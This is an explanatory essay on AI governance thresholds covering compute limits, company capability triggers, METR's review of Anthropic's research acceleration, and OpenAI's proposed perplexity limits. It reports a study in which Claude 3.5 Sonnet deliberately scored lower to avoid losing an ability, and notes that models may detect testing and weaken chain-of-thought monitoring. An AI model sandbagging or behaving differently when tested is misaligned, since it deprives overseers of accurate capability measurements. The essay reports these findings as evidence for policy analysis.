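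*Inference-time compute* can greatly improve a model's results on hard problems, but it never adds to the training total that the developer reports. A model with 200 billion active parameters needs about 4 × 10^14 operations to write a 1,000-token answer. If it reasons for 100,000 tokens first, it needs about 100 times as much. If a user runs it 100 times like that and keeps the best answer, the total is about 4 × 10^18 operations, or 10,000 times as much as answering once without the reasoning.

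A model's capability depends partly on how much its user can spend on running it, which a developer can't know before training. Training compute is therefore a poor guide to the most a model can do for a rich company or a government, though a somewhat better guide to what it can do for an amateur who can't afford thousands of long attempts. That difference will narrow as prices fall.

Developers can also spread one training run across several distant data centres, which does not change how much compute counts under the law but makes the run harder for outsiders to notice.

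### Compute as a first filter

Defenders of compute thresholds have known about most of these weaknesses for years. AI governance researchers Lennart Heim and Leonie Koessler argued in 2024 that compute should serve only as a first filter. A regulator would use it to find models that deserve a closer look, then test those models before deciding what their developers must do. Matteo Pistillo and his co-authors also defended compute as an initial filter.

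Transformer's *Abandon compute thresholds at your peril*, written soon after the governor vetoed SB 1047, defends compute thresholds on grounds of cost. Tests for dangerous abilities are slow and expensive. If a law required them for every new model, large companies could pay for them, but many start-ups could not. Most of the tests would also be wasted, because nobody expects a small, weak model to help build a weapon. The law therefore needs a way to select which models to test, and compute is a better guide to ability than the other quantities it could use, such as the number of users.

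The article proposes a threshold somewhat above the compute of models already known to be safe. Developers would test every model above it, and if the tests found nothing dangerous, the regulator would raise the threshold for the next generation. The article leaves open whether thresholds should eventually be lowered instead, as better algorithms give smaller models dangerous abilities.

Sara Hooker, a computer scientist, doubted in a 2024 essay that compute could serve even this limited purpose. She thought the relationship between compute and risk was too uncertain, and changed too quickly, for a fixed number to identify the risky models. Dean Ball also doubted it, because developers have commercial reasons to use less compute.

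In 2024, Transformer could still write that the frontier language models had consistently been the ones trained with the most compute. By 2026, several Claude models had reached the frontier with less compute than Grok 3, which passed 10^26. This supports the critics on one important point, because a threshold of 10^26 would have required testing for Grok 3 but not for those Claude models.

Compute is still useful for comparing one company's models from the same period, where larger models tend to be more capable. Fable 5.2 has a larger pretrained base than Opus 5.5 and scores 179.4 on Anthropic's index, compared with 177.4. The relationship is much weaker between companies that use different methods, and between models from different years. This is a stronger reason to update any compute threshold regularly than to stop using compute altogether.

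The filter defence also implies that the threshold should be set low enough to catch too many models rather than too few. If a harmless model is above the threshold, tests will show that it is harmless, and the developer loses some time and money. But nobody is obliged to test a dangerous model below the threshold, so that mistake goes uncorrected. At 10^26, the threshold now misses some of the best models.

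American state laws don't fully follow this design. SB 53 uses compute to decide who must disclose information, but it doesn't use state test results to decide what happens next. The EU's rules come closer, because they let evidence about a particular model override the compute threshold in either direction.

### The dispute over 10^25

Since June 2026, Anthropic has called for lowering the compute threshold for large developers to 10^25, according to 机器之心. By October, a federal bill that Anthropic had drafted was circulating in Congress. It included that threshold and a separate test for catastrophe, based on 50 casualties or $1 billion in damage.

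David Sacks, a former AI adviser to the Trump administration, accepted in an October 17 post that some of the bill's ideas could be reasonable for true frontier companies, but warned that it would "eventually sweep in most of Silicon Valley" (24/7 Wall St., *Anthropic's AI Safety Bill Reaches Beyond Big Tech, Sacks Warns*, 2026). On November 30 he added that large companies could absorb the costs more easily than smaller rivals. He put the leading models at about 10^27 operations, which would make the proposed 10^25 threshold 100 times too low to mark the frontier (EconoTimes, *David Sacks Warns Proposed 10²⁵-FLOPs AI Threshold Could Raise Costs*, 2026).

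Kaplan's disclosure came four days later and is hard to reconcile with that comparison. If frontier models can be trained with fewer than 10^26 operations, then 10^25 is more than a tenth of what some of them use. Sacks may still be right about the largest models. Nesov guesses that Anthropic's next big pretraining run, which the company has delayed, will take about 1.5 × 10^27 operations. Training compute probably varies by a factor of ten or more among frontier models in late 2026, so no single figure describes them all.

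His point about start-ups is stronger. Under the assumptions in the table of costs, 10^25 operations cost about $14 million in rented chips, which a well-funded start-up can afford. The price will keep falling. But "most of Silicon Valley" seems a considerable exaggeration for now, because most start-ups build products on other companies' models. A definition like SB 53's would cover them only if they used more than 10^25 operations of their own.

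A revenue test would also change how a lower compute threshold would affect start-ups. If the law kept its heaviest duties for companies with over $500 million in revenue, a small developer above 10^25 might only have to publish a short report on each model. But that burden may grow. The Governor of California's *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (2026) announces recommendations for baseline standards that all AI companies must follow, with independent testing during training, development and deployment. A start-up might struggle to pay for that testing.

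AB 1, a bill introduced in the California legislature on December 7, would lower SB 53's threshold to 10^25. According to Mowshowitz (2026), whose *RTFB* is a sympathetic reading of the bill, it would also place outside evaluators inside companies and strengthen enforcement. The Department of Technology's first recommendations on SB 53's definitions are due by January 1, 2027. The department stopped accepting public comments on June 1, six months before Kaplan's disclosure, but the law requires it to consider recent evidence.

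The law says the definition of "frontier model" should apply to models "at the frontier of artificial intelligence development". If Kaplan is right about his own company's models, 10^26 fails that test. The department must also consider whether developers can tell in advance that the law will cover them, whether outsiders can verify this, and how simple the definition is. Those criteria favour keeping compute as the measure and changing the number, since test results are harder to predict and to check. But the department must also consider the thresholds in federal law, and align with a federal definition where that suits the state law's purposes. If Congress passed the Great American AI Act with its threshold of 10^26, California could move back towards that higher number.

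Most of the dispute is about models trained with between 10^25 and 10^26 FLOP. Kumar and Manning's median forecasts for the end of 2026 were 77 models above the lower threshold and 24 above the higher one, which imply about 53 in between. Suppose that testing each of these costs $1 million, and that the tests would prevent a $1 billion catastrophe if one of the models could cause it. Testing all 53 would cost $53 million, which is worth spending if the chance that the group contains such a model is above about 5%. If the tests would detect such a model only half the time, the chance has to be above about 11%.

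Nobody outside the companies can fill in those numbers properly yet. Developers could settle part of the question by publishing each model's training compute, including how much went into reinforcement learning and synthetic data. That would show how many of the models in between come from large companies such as Anthropic and Google, and how many come from companies that would struggle with the cost. If nearly all come from large companies, Sacks's objection would be much weaker.

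Tests of the smaller developers' models would do more to settle where the threshold should be. If models trained with 2 × 10^25 or 5 × 10^25 operations can already give serious help with a biological weapon or a major cyberattack, a threshold of 10^26 is too high, however much a lower one would cost start-ups. If careful tests keep finding that only models trained with much more compute can do this, the main reason for choosing 10^25 is to prepare for next year's models. If some models below 10^25 turn out to be just as dangerous, neither 10^25 nor 10^26 is the right threshold.

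## Capability triggers in company safety frameworks

If compute is only loosely tied to danger, an alternative is to measure what a model can do. The largest AI developers already promise to do this in their safety frameworks. Anthropic published its first framework in September 2023, and OpenAI and Google DeepMind soon followed. Most of the capability triggers in these frameworks are phrases such as "significantly help", so someone has to design a test for the phrase, score the model on it and decide how to act on the score. The company that built the model usually does all three.

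### A biological trigger, from wording to decision

The version of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) that took effect on July 8 has a trigger for models that can "significantly help" people with basic technical backgrounds, such as an undergraduate science degree, to make and use chemical or biological weapons capable of catastrophic damage. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) has a similar trigger, called High, for models that give novices "meaningful counterfactual assistance" in creating known biological or chemical threats. Google DeepMind's September 2025 framework refers to helping people with low to medium resources in ways that add severe expected harm.

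"Counterfactual" means compared with what the novice could have done otherwise, and OpenAI uses the tools available in 2021 as the baseline. If OpenAI instead compared each model with the previous year's, every new model might add only a little help, and the total could grow very large without any model reaching the trigger.

Anthropic's system card for Claude Opus 4, the safety report it published with the model in May 2025, shows how a company applies such a trigger. Participants wrote plans for acquiring a biological weapon, some with only basic internet resources and others with the model's help as well. Graders then scored the plans. The average was 25% without the model and 63% with it:

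uplift = 63% ÷ 25% ≈ 2.5

Anthropic had decided that an uplift of 5 would mean significant additional risk, while 2.8 or less would keep the risk acceptable. Taken at face value, the result of 2.5 was within the acceptable range. But each average had a margin of 13 percentage points, so the ratio could have been as low as 50 ÷ 38 ≈ 1.3 or as high as 76 ÷ 12 ≈ 6.3. If the upper cut-off of 5 applied to this ratio alone, no model could have reached it, because even perfect plans would have given only 100 ÷ 25 = 4.

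Anthropic couldn't rule out that Opus 4 had reached the trigger, so it released the model with stronger protections, called ASL-3, which include security against theft of the model and software that blocks dangerous answers. In July 2025, OpenAI similarly treated ChatGPT agent as High without definitive evidence that it could help a novice cause severe harm. The following month, Google DeepMind reported that Gemini 2.5 Deep Think had reached an early-warning level for such weapons. In practice, the companies had become more cautious, asking whether they could show that a model was below the trigger rather than whether it was above.

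Later results left less doubt, and Anthropic judged that Claude Mythos Preview had probably crossed the trigger, according to *CB Threat Models*, a summary of the company's assessments. Anthropic called the catastrophic risk that remained with safeguards in place "very low but not negligible".

Anthropic's next biological trigger covers new weapons that could have consequences comparable to or worse than those of COVID-19. A model reaches it if a well-resourced team could use the model instead of recruiting one of the few suitable specialists, of whom there are perhaps hundreds worldwide. Anthropic reworded this trigger in May 2026 to "better track the threat model of concern", and the policy does not specify a test or passing score for it. In August, Webull reports, the company did not go as far as saying that its models had reached it. Anthropic rated the risk as low but stressed that it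 was very uncertain.

Safeguards can also fail after a trigger has worked. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* reports that the filters did not run on contractors' conversations from May 2025 to April 2026. Anthropic fixed the gap and found no evidence of misuse. Testing the model's biology knowledge could not have revealed the gap, because the fault was in how the company had connected its filters.

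### Triggers for faster AI research

The companies also worry that AI will speed up AI research until new dangers appear faster than anyone can prepare for them. Anthropic's trigger is met if its models could replace all its research scientists and engineers at no more than five times the cost. It is also met if there is a "dramatic acceleration" of AI progress, meaning that the rate of progress doubles, plausibly due in large part to AI doing the research.

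The policy explains that doubling the rate of progress means making two normal years' progress in one year. If a normal year brings three times as much compute and a threefold gain in efficiency, the combined gain is 3 × 3 = 9, and a year at double the rate brings a gain of 9 × 9 = 81. The result depends heavily on what counts as normal. Anthropic's policy of October 2024 put the average yearly gain between 2018 and 2024 at about 35-fold, so doubling the rate meant a gain of 35 × 35, which it rounded to 1,000.

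| Company and version | Research trigger | Consequence |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, July 2026 | Twice the normal rate of progress, or replacing all its researchers | Stronger security, logs of AI development, outside review |
| OpenAI High, 2025 | Like giving every researcher a very good mid-career engineer as an assistant | Stronger security |
| OpenAI Critical, 2025 | Superhuman research agent, or one-fifth of the time that a similar improvement took in 2024 | Halt development until OpenAI has specified adequate safeguards |
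| Google DeepMind, 2024 | Significant acceleration, for example threefold algorithmic progress | Stronger security |
| Google DeepMind, 2025 | Substantial acceleration from historical rates | Stronger security |

OpenAI's Critical trigger requires a speed-up of about five times, sustained for several months. A company progressing at twice its normal rate would meet Anthropic's trigger but still be far from OpenAI's, which has a more drastic consequence. Google DeepMind replaced its example of a threefold speed-up with a general phrase in February 2025.

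These triggers also measure different things. Kahn (2026), in *OpenAI lays out its progress towards 'recursive self-improvement'*, reports that OpenAI's agents do three days' work for every day its human researchers do. That doesn't make progress four times as fast. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, gives a rough calculation of the difference. Capability also depends on training compute, so doubling overall progress without extra compute growth would require algorithms to improve perhaps two to three times as fast. Researchers also need compute for experiments. If labour and experiments matter equally, the required increase in labour is the square of the increase in algorithmic progress:

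2² = 4 to 3² = 9 times as much labour.

OpenAI's figure would be at the bottom of that range, even if a day of an agent's work were worth as much as a researcher's. Cotra thinks a company would need still more to keep up the faster pace, because each new improvement is harder to find than the last.

### Why the scores are unstable

A test *saturates* when models do so well on it that it no longer separates a worrying model from an ordinary one. One of Anthropic's tests asked a model to speed up the code for training a small language model. The cut-off was a fourfold speed-up, which Anthropic thought would take a skilled person four to eight hours. Opus 4 sped the code up about 3 times in May 2025. Six months later Opus 4.5 sped it up about 16.5 times, but Anthropic still didn't conclude that the model could do a researcher's job, so the cut-off had marked an ability well short of the one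 the company feared.

*Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a reader's summary of the company's report, notes that Anthropic's best task-based tests of AI research had saturated. Anthropic still rated the risk from automated research as low, but less confidently than before. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), from the nonprofit evaluator METR, finds that AI R&D abilities are becoming harder to measure as they improve.

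When a company has no more usable tests, it has to rely more on opinion. In its first risk report, from February 2026, Anthropic supported its conclusion with a survey of how its staff used the models. METR (2026) reviewed the report and found that it did not adequately support its conclusion. The survey was small, its questions were coarse, and earlier METR research had shown that it is hard to get well-calibrated answers to such questions.

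A model's score also depends on how much compute the tester lets it use. The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) gave models different token budgets for the same tasks. It summarised the results as a *time horizon*, which is how long a skilled person would need for tasks that the model completes 80% of the time. AISI's *More compute, more capability* reports that raising the budget from 2.5 million to 50 million tokens per task increased the best models' time horizon on a set of hacking tasks from about 2 hours to 14.

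In hacking and software tasks, the compute an agent needs grows roughly in line with the time a person would need. An hour-long task takes millions of tokens and a week-long task takes billions. A fixed token budget therefore cuts off the longest tasks first, so a model may fail only because it ran out of tokens. No model completed one simulated attack, which would take an expert about 20 hours, until AISI allowed at least 30 million tokens.

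If a framework set a trigger at a horizon of eight hours, the same model would be safely below it on the small budget and well above it on the large one. The error also grows over time, because newer models gain more from extra compute. AISI estimated that progress among models released over the past year was about 60% faster at the larger budget. On a set of health questions, however, every model's score levelled off within the usual budget, probably because the models couldn't check their own answers. A cut-off for hacking or AI research should therefore specify a budget, and ideally testers should raise the budget until the score stops rising.

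Models may also recognise when they are being tested, as Volkswagen's software did. In a 2024 study by Apollo Research, Claude 3.5 Sonnet read documents indicating that a high score in arithmetic would lead to the removal of its mathematical ability. Its accuracy fell to 34%, compared with 99% when it had a reason to do well. The set-up was artificial, but a capability trigger also attaches consequences for the model to a high score. Under OpenAI's framework, testers should find methods that overcome such underperformance or assume a cautious upper bound on what the model can do. The second option is safer, but setting the bound is a matter of judgment.

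### How the triggers changed

Companies have often revised their frameworks, sometimes very shortly before a model reached a trigger.

| Date | Revision | Company's reason |
|---|---|---|
| October 2024 | Anthropic stops naming tests in advance and drops a sixfold buffer below its triggers | Tests date quickly, and the science can't support an exact buffer |
| October 2024 | Anthropic's trigger for models that can copy themselves and survive on their own only prompts more testing | The original level did not justify ASL-3 safeguards |
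| April 2025 | OpenAI reduces four risk levels to two and tracks self-improvement separately | Focus on the safeguards that stronger models will need |
| May 14, 2025 | Anthropic excludes sophisticated insiders from the threats ASL-3 security must stop | Theft by a few employees adds little to these risks |
| February 2026 | Anthropic drops its promise to pause regardless of competitors | One company can't keep the overall risk low |
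| July 8, 2026 | Anthropic's research trigger requires progress to be faster than before, not merely faster than it would be without AI | Only real acceleration suggests runaway progress |

In May 2025, Anthropic narrowed its ASL-3 security standard eight days before it released Opus 4, the first model for which it used ASL-3. Its explanation is plausible for biological weapons, since a publicly known way around the filters could reach far more people than a stolen model would. But outsiders can't tell from it whether Anthropic would have made the same change if stopping insiders had been easy.

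The February 2026 revision was much larger. GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* explains that the original policy committed Anthropic to pausing development and deployment if it couldn't put adequate safeguards in place before reaching the next level. A later version of the *Responsible Scaling Policy* allowed Anthropic to deploy a model beyond a trigger only with the ASL-3 safeguards. The current policy separates what Anthropic plans to do on its own from what it recommends for the whole industry, and Anthropic doesn't unconditionally promise to follow the recommendations. Anthropic reasons that if careful developers paused alone, the least careful would set the pace. It still promises to delay if it has a highly capable model and clear evidence that no competitor will have one soon, or if all its relevant competitors have strong safeguards.

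That argument is reasonable, but the company decides whether its lead is clear or its competitors are safe. The company also admits in the same policy that its research trigger "has proven difficult to operationalize". Mowshowitz observes in *Anthropic Risk Report* that the definitions have become more detailed. He also complains that versions of his objections are sometimes conceded in the August report without any change to its conclusions.

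OpenAI's 2025 revision of its Preparedness Framework drew similar criticism. The forum post *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework* praises the clearer structure but argues that the framework "isn't much of a commitment" because it doesn't specify how confident OpenAI must be that its safeguards work.

In *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities*, published on August 7, 2026, OpenAI announced that it couldn't rule out that its coming model Astra had reached the Critical level in cybersecurity, a trigger in its safety framework. *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (Constantin, 2026) reports that by August 18 OpenAI was rewriting the framework, and that new monitoring would add about 20% to its compute costs. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* links the new safeguards both to Astra and to a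 security incident involving Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models.

On September 1, OpenAI's *Path to Astra* confirmed the Critical rating and described stronger safeguards for the release. The 2025 framework had called for a halt in development until OpenAI specified adequate safeguards for a Critical model. The trigger had an effect, since OpenAI reported bad news about its own product and paid for more monitoring. But OpenAI also set the conditions for continuing, and it wrote most of them after the model had arrived.

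### METR's assessment of Anthropic

METR, an outside group, has checked the research trigger. Its staff worked at Anthropic from August 12 to October 29, 2026, interviewed about 15 employees, and studied internal data on test results, compute, staffing and AI use. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) puts the effort at about two and a half full-time people. METR took no payment, but Anthropic gave it free use of its models.

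METR judged that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. Much of the public evidence comes from Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, a combined test score.

| Estimate | Multiple of the earlier rate |
|---|---|
| METR's overall judgment | About 2, though 1.3 or 3 would not surprise it |
| Anthropic's index | 1.9 (95% interval 1.5 to 2.8) |
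| The same index, analysed in other ways | 1.1 to 2.9 |
| Models from all developers included | 1.4 |

Anthropic's trigger of 2 lies inside the interval. Bot Mutiny explains that the 1.4 figure may mean that Anthropic understated its earlier progress, which would make the recent gain look too large, or that other developers tune their models to the tests more than Anthropic does. The acceleration may also not extend to messier work that a computer can't easily grade.

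The trigger's second condition is that AI plausibly caused much of the speed-up. Chan and Huamani (2026) report in *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* that METR could "confidently" rule out faster growth in training compute as the explanation. METR guessed that AI was responsible for about 80% of the current acceleration. If the rate of progress had exactly doubled, AI's contribution alone would have raised it to 1.8 times the old rate. That would be enough, because the policy requires only that a substantial contribution be plausible.

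But readers can't check most of the reasoning. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative. Anthropic said it wanted to remove confidential information that could speed up other developers, which is a real concern for a report about how to make AI research faster. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) adds that METR did not have unrestricted access to internal systems or unreleased models. METR kept the right to disclose that redactions had occurred and whether its findings depended on them.

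METR also compared the public and private versions of Anthropic's August risk report. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that Anthropic wrote in the public version that AI was speeding up its research significantly, "but not yet by a factor of 2". In the private version, its central estimate was slightly below 2. Anthropic thought this estimate was more likely too high than too low, but found it plausible that the true figure exceeded 2. METR calculated 1.97 from one of the company's leading indicators. The public wording was arguably true, but "about 2" would have been more informative.

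In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that catastrophic risk from Anthropic's models as of July 15 was low, but thought it plausible that those models had already crossed the company's early-warning threshold. Anthropic had revised the research trigger only a week earlier. Based on METR's figures, the revision probably made little difference, because overall progress was faster than before.

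Cotra, who works at METR but did not work on the assessment, thinks it shows that Anthropic has already crossed the trigger. She quotes Anthropic's warning, in the filing for its sale of shares, that it "may imminently meet" the threshold. Once Anthropic concludes that a model has crossed the trigger, it must obtain an outside review of any significantly redacted risk report that covers the model. Its promise to delay development if it has a clear lead also begins to apply.

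Published test results might not have revealed the acceleration. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) points out that someone looking only at released models could argue that progress jumped once and then returned to its old pace. The estimate rose from about 1.7 to 1.9 when METR included more internal models. Outside evaluators therefore need access to internal models to check this trigger.

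### Banks that measured their own risk

Banks are the closest precedent for companies whose own measurements determine how strictly a rule applies to them. A bank must hold capital in proportion to the riskiness of its loans. Under an international agreement called Basel II, which took effect in Germany in 2007, large banks could estimate that risk with their own models once a supervisor had approved them. The required capital was

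8% × risk weight × size of the loan,

and the risk weight depended largely on the bank's estimate of how likely the borrower was to default. For a standard company loan under the Basel formula, a 1% chance of default gave a risk weight of about 92%, while a 0.5% chance gave about 70%. On a loan of €100 million, the lower estimate reduced the required capital from about €7.4 million to €5.6 million.

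*The Limits of Model-Based Regulation* (Behn, Haselmann and Vig, 2022) used German records of individual loans to test what banks did with this freedom. Banks moved their loans to the new system in stages, so for several years the same bank had some loans under its own models and others under the old fixed weights. Comparing the two groups within a bank ruled out the explanation that riskier banks had chosen the new system. The researchers could also compare loans to the same firm.

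The banks' estimates under the new system were too low by about 0.5 to 1 percentage point. Loans already under the banks' own models had lower reported risk than loans not yet moved to them, yet defaulted more often. The banks also charged higher interest on these loans, which suggests they knew about the extra risk. Underreporting was worse at banks that had more to gain from it.

International regulators let banks keep using their own models but limited how much a bank could benefit from them. In 2017 they agreed on an *output floor*, which requires a bank's total risk-weighted assets to be at least 72.5% of the total under the standard weights. If the standard weights give €100 billion and the bank's own models give €60 billion, the bank must use €72.5 billion. Its required capital rises from €4.8 billion to €5.8 billion. The European Union began phasing in the floor at 50% in 2025 and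 plans to reach 72.5% in 2030.

An AI regulator could copy this by setting minimum safeguards from a simple outside measure, whatever the company's own tests found. A company could still use its tests to justify doing more than the minimum, but not less. Finding such a measure is difficult. Banking already had standard risk weights, though they were crude, whereas the simplest measure for AI is training compute, which now misses some of the best models.

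Another difference that may matter more is that borrowers default every year, so researchers could compare the banks' predictions with what happened. Checking a biological trigger the same way would be unacceptable because it would mean waiting for attacks. The research trigger is easier to check because faster progress shows up in later models, which probably explains why METR could test Anthropic's claim.

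### When a company's own trigger becomes law

GovAI notes that company frameworks served as a foundation for SB 53, New York's RAISE Act and the EU's AI Act. SB 53 requires large developers to publish a framework and comply with it. The framework must explain how the developer sets and assesses thresholds for dangerous capabilities. If a developer breaks its framework, California's attorney general can seek up to $1 million per violation.

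The developer may also change the framework, provided it publishes the new version and its reasons within 30 days of a material change. A developer can therefore break the law by ignoring a trigger, but usually not by loosening it beforehand. This gives companies a reason to promise less, since the attorney general can enforce a precise trigger more easily than a vague one. They do have to loosen the trigger in public, though. SB 53 also forbids materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, unless they were reasonable and made in good faith.

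Developers can sign the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI to show that they comply with the AI Act. Signatories with systemic-risk models must define measurable risk tiers based on what their models can do, including at least one tier the model hasn't reached yet. If a developer finds the risk unacceptable, it must reduce the risk before going ahead. The Commission can fine developers that break the Act up to 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

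The EU's requirement for measurable tiers conflicts with the direction of Anthropic's policy, in which the company warns that it can't yet be highly specific in advance about which tests will determine whether a model has crossed a threshold. A developer could technically meet the requirement with a tier that is measurable but easy to stay below, so the Commission needs enough expertise to reject badly chosen tiers.

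Companies have also begun to separate their legal promises from their voluntary ones. In May, OpenAI (2026) announced its *Frontier Governance Framework*, which explains how the company's practices meet California's law and the EU code. The *Frontier Governance Framework* says that the Preparedness Framework may define catastrophic risk differently and doesn't depend on legal compute thresholds. Anthropic also deals with statutory definitions in separate compliance documents. The attorney general may therefore be able to enforce only the compliance document, even when the best-known triggers are in the voluntary framework.

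## Numeric limits on AI development

A company that reaches a capability trigger has to add safeguards before it can continue, while one that reaches a numeric limit has to stop. The measurement might be the same, but an error does far more harm under a limit. If a test wrongly puts a model just past a trigger, the developer pays for security it didn't need. If the same error happens at a limit, the developer gives up a project that may have cost hundreds of millions of dollars, while a competitor with a slightly lower reading continues. A limit therefore gives everyone involved more reason to dispute the measurement and to suspect the others of cheating.

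In November 2026, OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, proposed that AI developers agree on numeric limits. Governments have used such limits for much longer, mostly in arms control.

### Cruisers of 10,000 tons

The Washington Naval Treaty of 1922 stopped an expensive race between the United States, Britain and Japan to build battleships. France and Italy also signed, and all five countries accepted caps on their total battleship tonnage. Other warships, except aircraft carriers, could weigh no more than 10,000 tons and carry no gun larger than 8 inches. The weight limit reflected Britain's wish to keep its newest cruisers, which weighed slightly less than 10,000 tons, more than it reflected how dangerous a cruiser was.

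Most cruisers built in the previous decade had been much smaller. After 1922 all five navies built cruisers close to the treaty limit, at about 10,000 tons with 8-inch guns, because anything smaller would probably have lost a fight with a rival's newest ship. The 1922 treaty also did not limit the number of cruisers, so much of the competition moved from battleships to cruisers until another treaty capped them in 1930.

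The treaty's rule for measuring weight was fairly good. A ship's weight included its crew, ammunition and stores but not its fuel, so a navy that needed to cross oceans didn't have to accept thinner armour to get long range. But nobody weighed the ships. Each navy reported its own figures, and some ships exceeded the limit. Japan's Myoko class came out at around 11,000 tons and Italy's Zara class at more than 11,500. Some of the excess was deliberate, and some was the weight ships ordinarily gain during construction. By the usual account, Britain found out about the Italian ships in 1936, when the Gorizia needed emergency repairs at Gibraltar and dockyard staff could see how heavy it was. American designers were so anxious to comply that their first treaty cruisers came out about 900 tons under the limit, leaving out armour they could lawfully have added.

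The limits on battleships worked much better than the limit on cruisers. The big navies scrapped or cancelled dozens of battleships and started very few new ones for more than a decade. A battleship is hard to hide, but an extra 1,000 tons in a cruiser's hull is nearly invisible from outside. Most proposed limits on AI are like the cruiser limit in that violations would be hard to see from outside.

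### Nuclear tests of 150 kilotons

In 1974 the United States and the Soviet Union agreed not to test nuclear weapons underground with a force of more than 150 kilotons, equal to 150,000 tons of TNT. Each side had to estimate the size of the other's explosions from the seismic waves they sent through the Earth. The magnitude of those waves rises with the logarithm of the explosion's yield, but it also depends on the rock. Commonly used formulas for the two main test sites are:

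Nevada: magnitude = 3.92 + 0.81 × log(yield)

Eastern Kazakhstan: magnitude = 4.45 + 0.75 × log(yield)

The rock deep under Nevada is hot and absorbs much of the wave, while the colder rock under Kazakhstan transmits it well. A lawful Soviet test of exactly 150 kilotons would therefore have a magnitude of about 6.08. An analyst who put that into the Nevada formula would get

log(yield) = (6.08 − 3.92) ÷ 0.81 ≈ 2.67,

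or about 460 kilotons, three times the limit.

American officials knew about this problem and corrected for part of it, but seismologists disagreed for years about how large the correction should be. In 1984 the Reagan administration told Congress that a number of Soviet tests were a "likely violation" of the treaty. The CIA revised its method in 1986, which lowered its estimates. In 1988 Congress's Office of Technology Assessment found the Soviet tests consistent with the limit.

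The two governments settled the matter by changing how they measured yield. In 1988 each let the other's scientists attend a test and lower a cable into a hole near the bomb. The shock wave crushes the cable as it spreads, and scientists can calculate the yield from the wave's speed close to the explosion, so the result doesn't depend on rock thousands of kilometres away. A 1990 protocol gave both sides the right to use such methods on larger tests, and the treaty entered into force that December, sixteen years after it was signed.

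Even with the right formula, a seismic estimate could be off by a factor of 1.5 or more, so a 150-kiloton test might be measured as 100 or 225 kilotons. The governments had partly prepared for errors with an understanding that one or two slight, unintended breaches a year would not count as violations, since a designer can't predict a bomb's yield exactly. Neither the naval treaty nor the AI proposals of 2026 include a similar allowance, although a developer can't predict exactly how capable a model will be either.

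### OpenAI's proposal

Pachocki (2026), in *Perplexity and Intelligence*, describes training a model as building a compressor, or equivalently a predictor, of a very large body of data. He thinks most of a model's intelligence comes from this process, so he wants developers to track how well it is going with a shared measure called perplexity. Its logarithm is the same thing as pretraining loss. To calculate it, as Raschka (2026), in *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing*, explains, one takes a text, looks up the probability the model gave to each token that really came next, takes the negative natural logarithm of each probability and averages the results:

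log-perplexity = −(ln p₁ + ln p₂ + … + ln pₙ) ÷ n

Suppose a model gave the right token a probability of 90%, then 50%, then 20%. The negative natural logarithms of these probabilities are 0.105, 0.693 and 1.609, and their average is 0.80. A model that gave every right token a probability of 100% would average 0. Perplexity is e raised to this average. A perplexity of 2 means that the model's uncertainty is, on average, the same as in a choice between two equally likely tokens.

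OpenAI published the log-perplexity of 13 models since GPT-3.5 on the same private sample of its own code. GPT-4o, from 2024, scored about 0.904, GPT-6.2 Astra scored 0.761, and a model that OpenAI had not released by November scored 0.732. The decline was uneven. In his blog post *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (thezvi, 2026), Zvi Mowshowitz observes that GPT-5.2 was hardly better than GPT-4 from almost three years earlier, and that steady improvement began with GPT-5.3.

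In *OpenAI proposes "common limits" for training, but*, Davidmanheim (2026) quotes the proposal's central paragraph. Pachocki expects "further transformative capabilities" when models reach a log-perplexity of about 0.68 to 0.70, but he doesn't know which ones, and today's tests may not cover them. He also expects current methods of checking models to work less well at that point, partly because models will more often detect that they are being tested. He wants developers to agree on how to evaluate such models before anyone uses them.

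Pachocki then proposes common limits "based on perplexity and other measurements". Developers would not cross each limit until they had reached a concrete milestone in understanding and monitoring models. His example is a successor to chain-of-thought monitors, which check the reasoning a model writes before it answers for signs of misbehaviour. The range of 0.68 to 0.70 is a forecast of where surprises may begin, and Pachocki doesn't say that the first limit should be there. OpenAI employees replied to critics that this wasn't yet a specific proposal.

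The plan therefore combines a rule with a standard. Anyone with the right data could tell when developers had to stop, but somebody would have to judge whether a new monitoring method was good enough for them to continue. If the developers made that judgment themselves, they would have an incentive to approve the method, because their training plan would be finished and their chips idle. A better draft would specify in advance what the new monitor had to catch, how often it had to catch it, and who would run the test.

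Perplexity has several advantages that Pachocki relies on, according to 机器之心. It sums up broad ability in one number, it doesn't saturate as easily as ordinary tests, and developers can measure it before reinforcement learning begins, which is when some of the risk may arise. He also concedes several weaknesses, including an unknown floor. Some text is unpredictable, so loss can't fall to zero, but nobody knows how low it can go. If the floor for OpenAI's code were 0.60, cutting the loss from 0.732 to 0.70 would remove about a quarter of the remaining avoidable error. If it were 0.40, the same cut would remove only about a tenth.

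### Why the curve steepened in 2026

*Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra, Denain and Cunningham, METR, 2026) fits two straight lines to OpenAI's figures. Log-perplexity fell by about 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by about 0.156 a year afterwards, 7.1 times as fast. The fit excludes the unreleased model. Other ways of fitting the trend give a speed-up of four to ten times.

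For a limit, the difference between these two rates is enormous. The unreleased model is 0.032 above the top of Pachocki's range and 0.052 above the bottom:

| Rate of decline | Time to reach 0.70 | Time to reach 0.68 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.022 a year | 1.5 years | 2.4 years |
| 0.156 a year | 2.5 months | 4 months |

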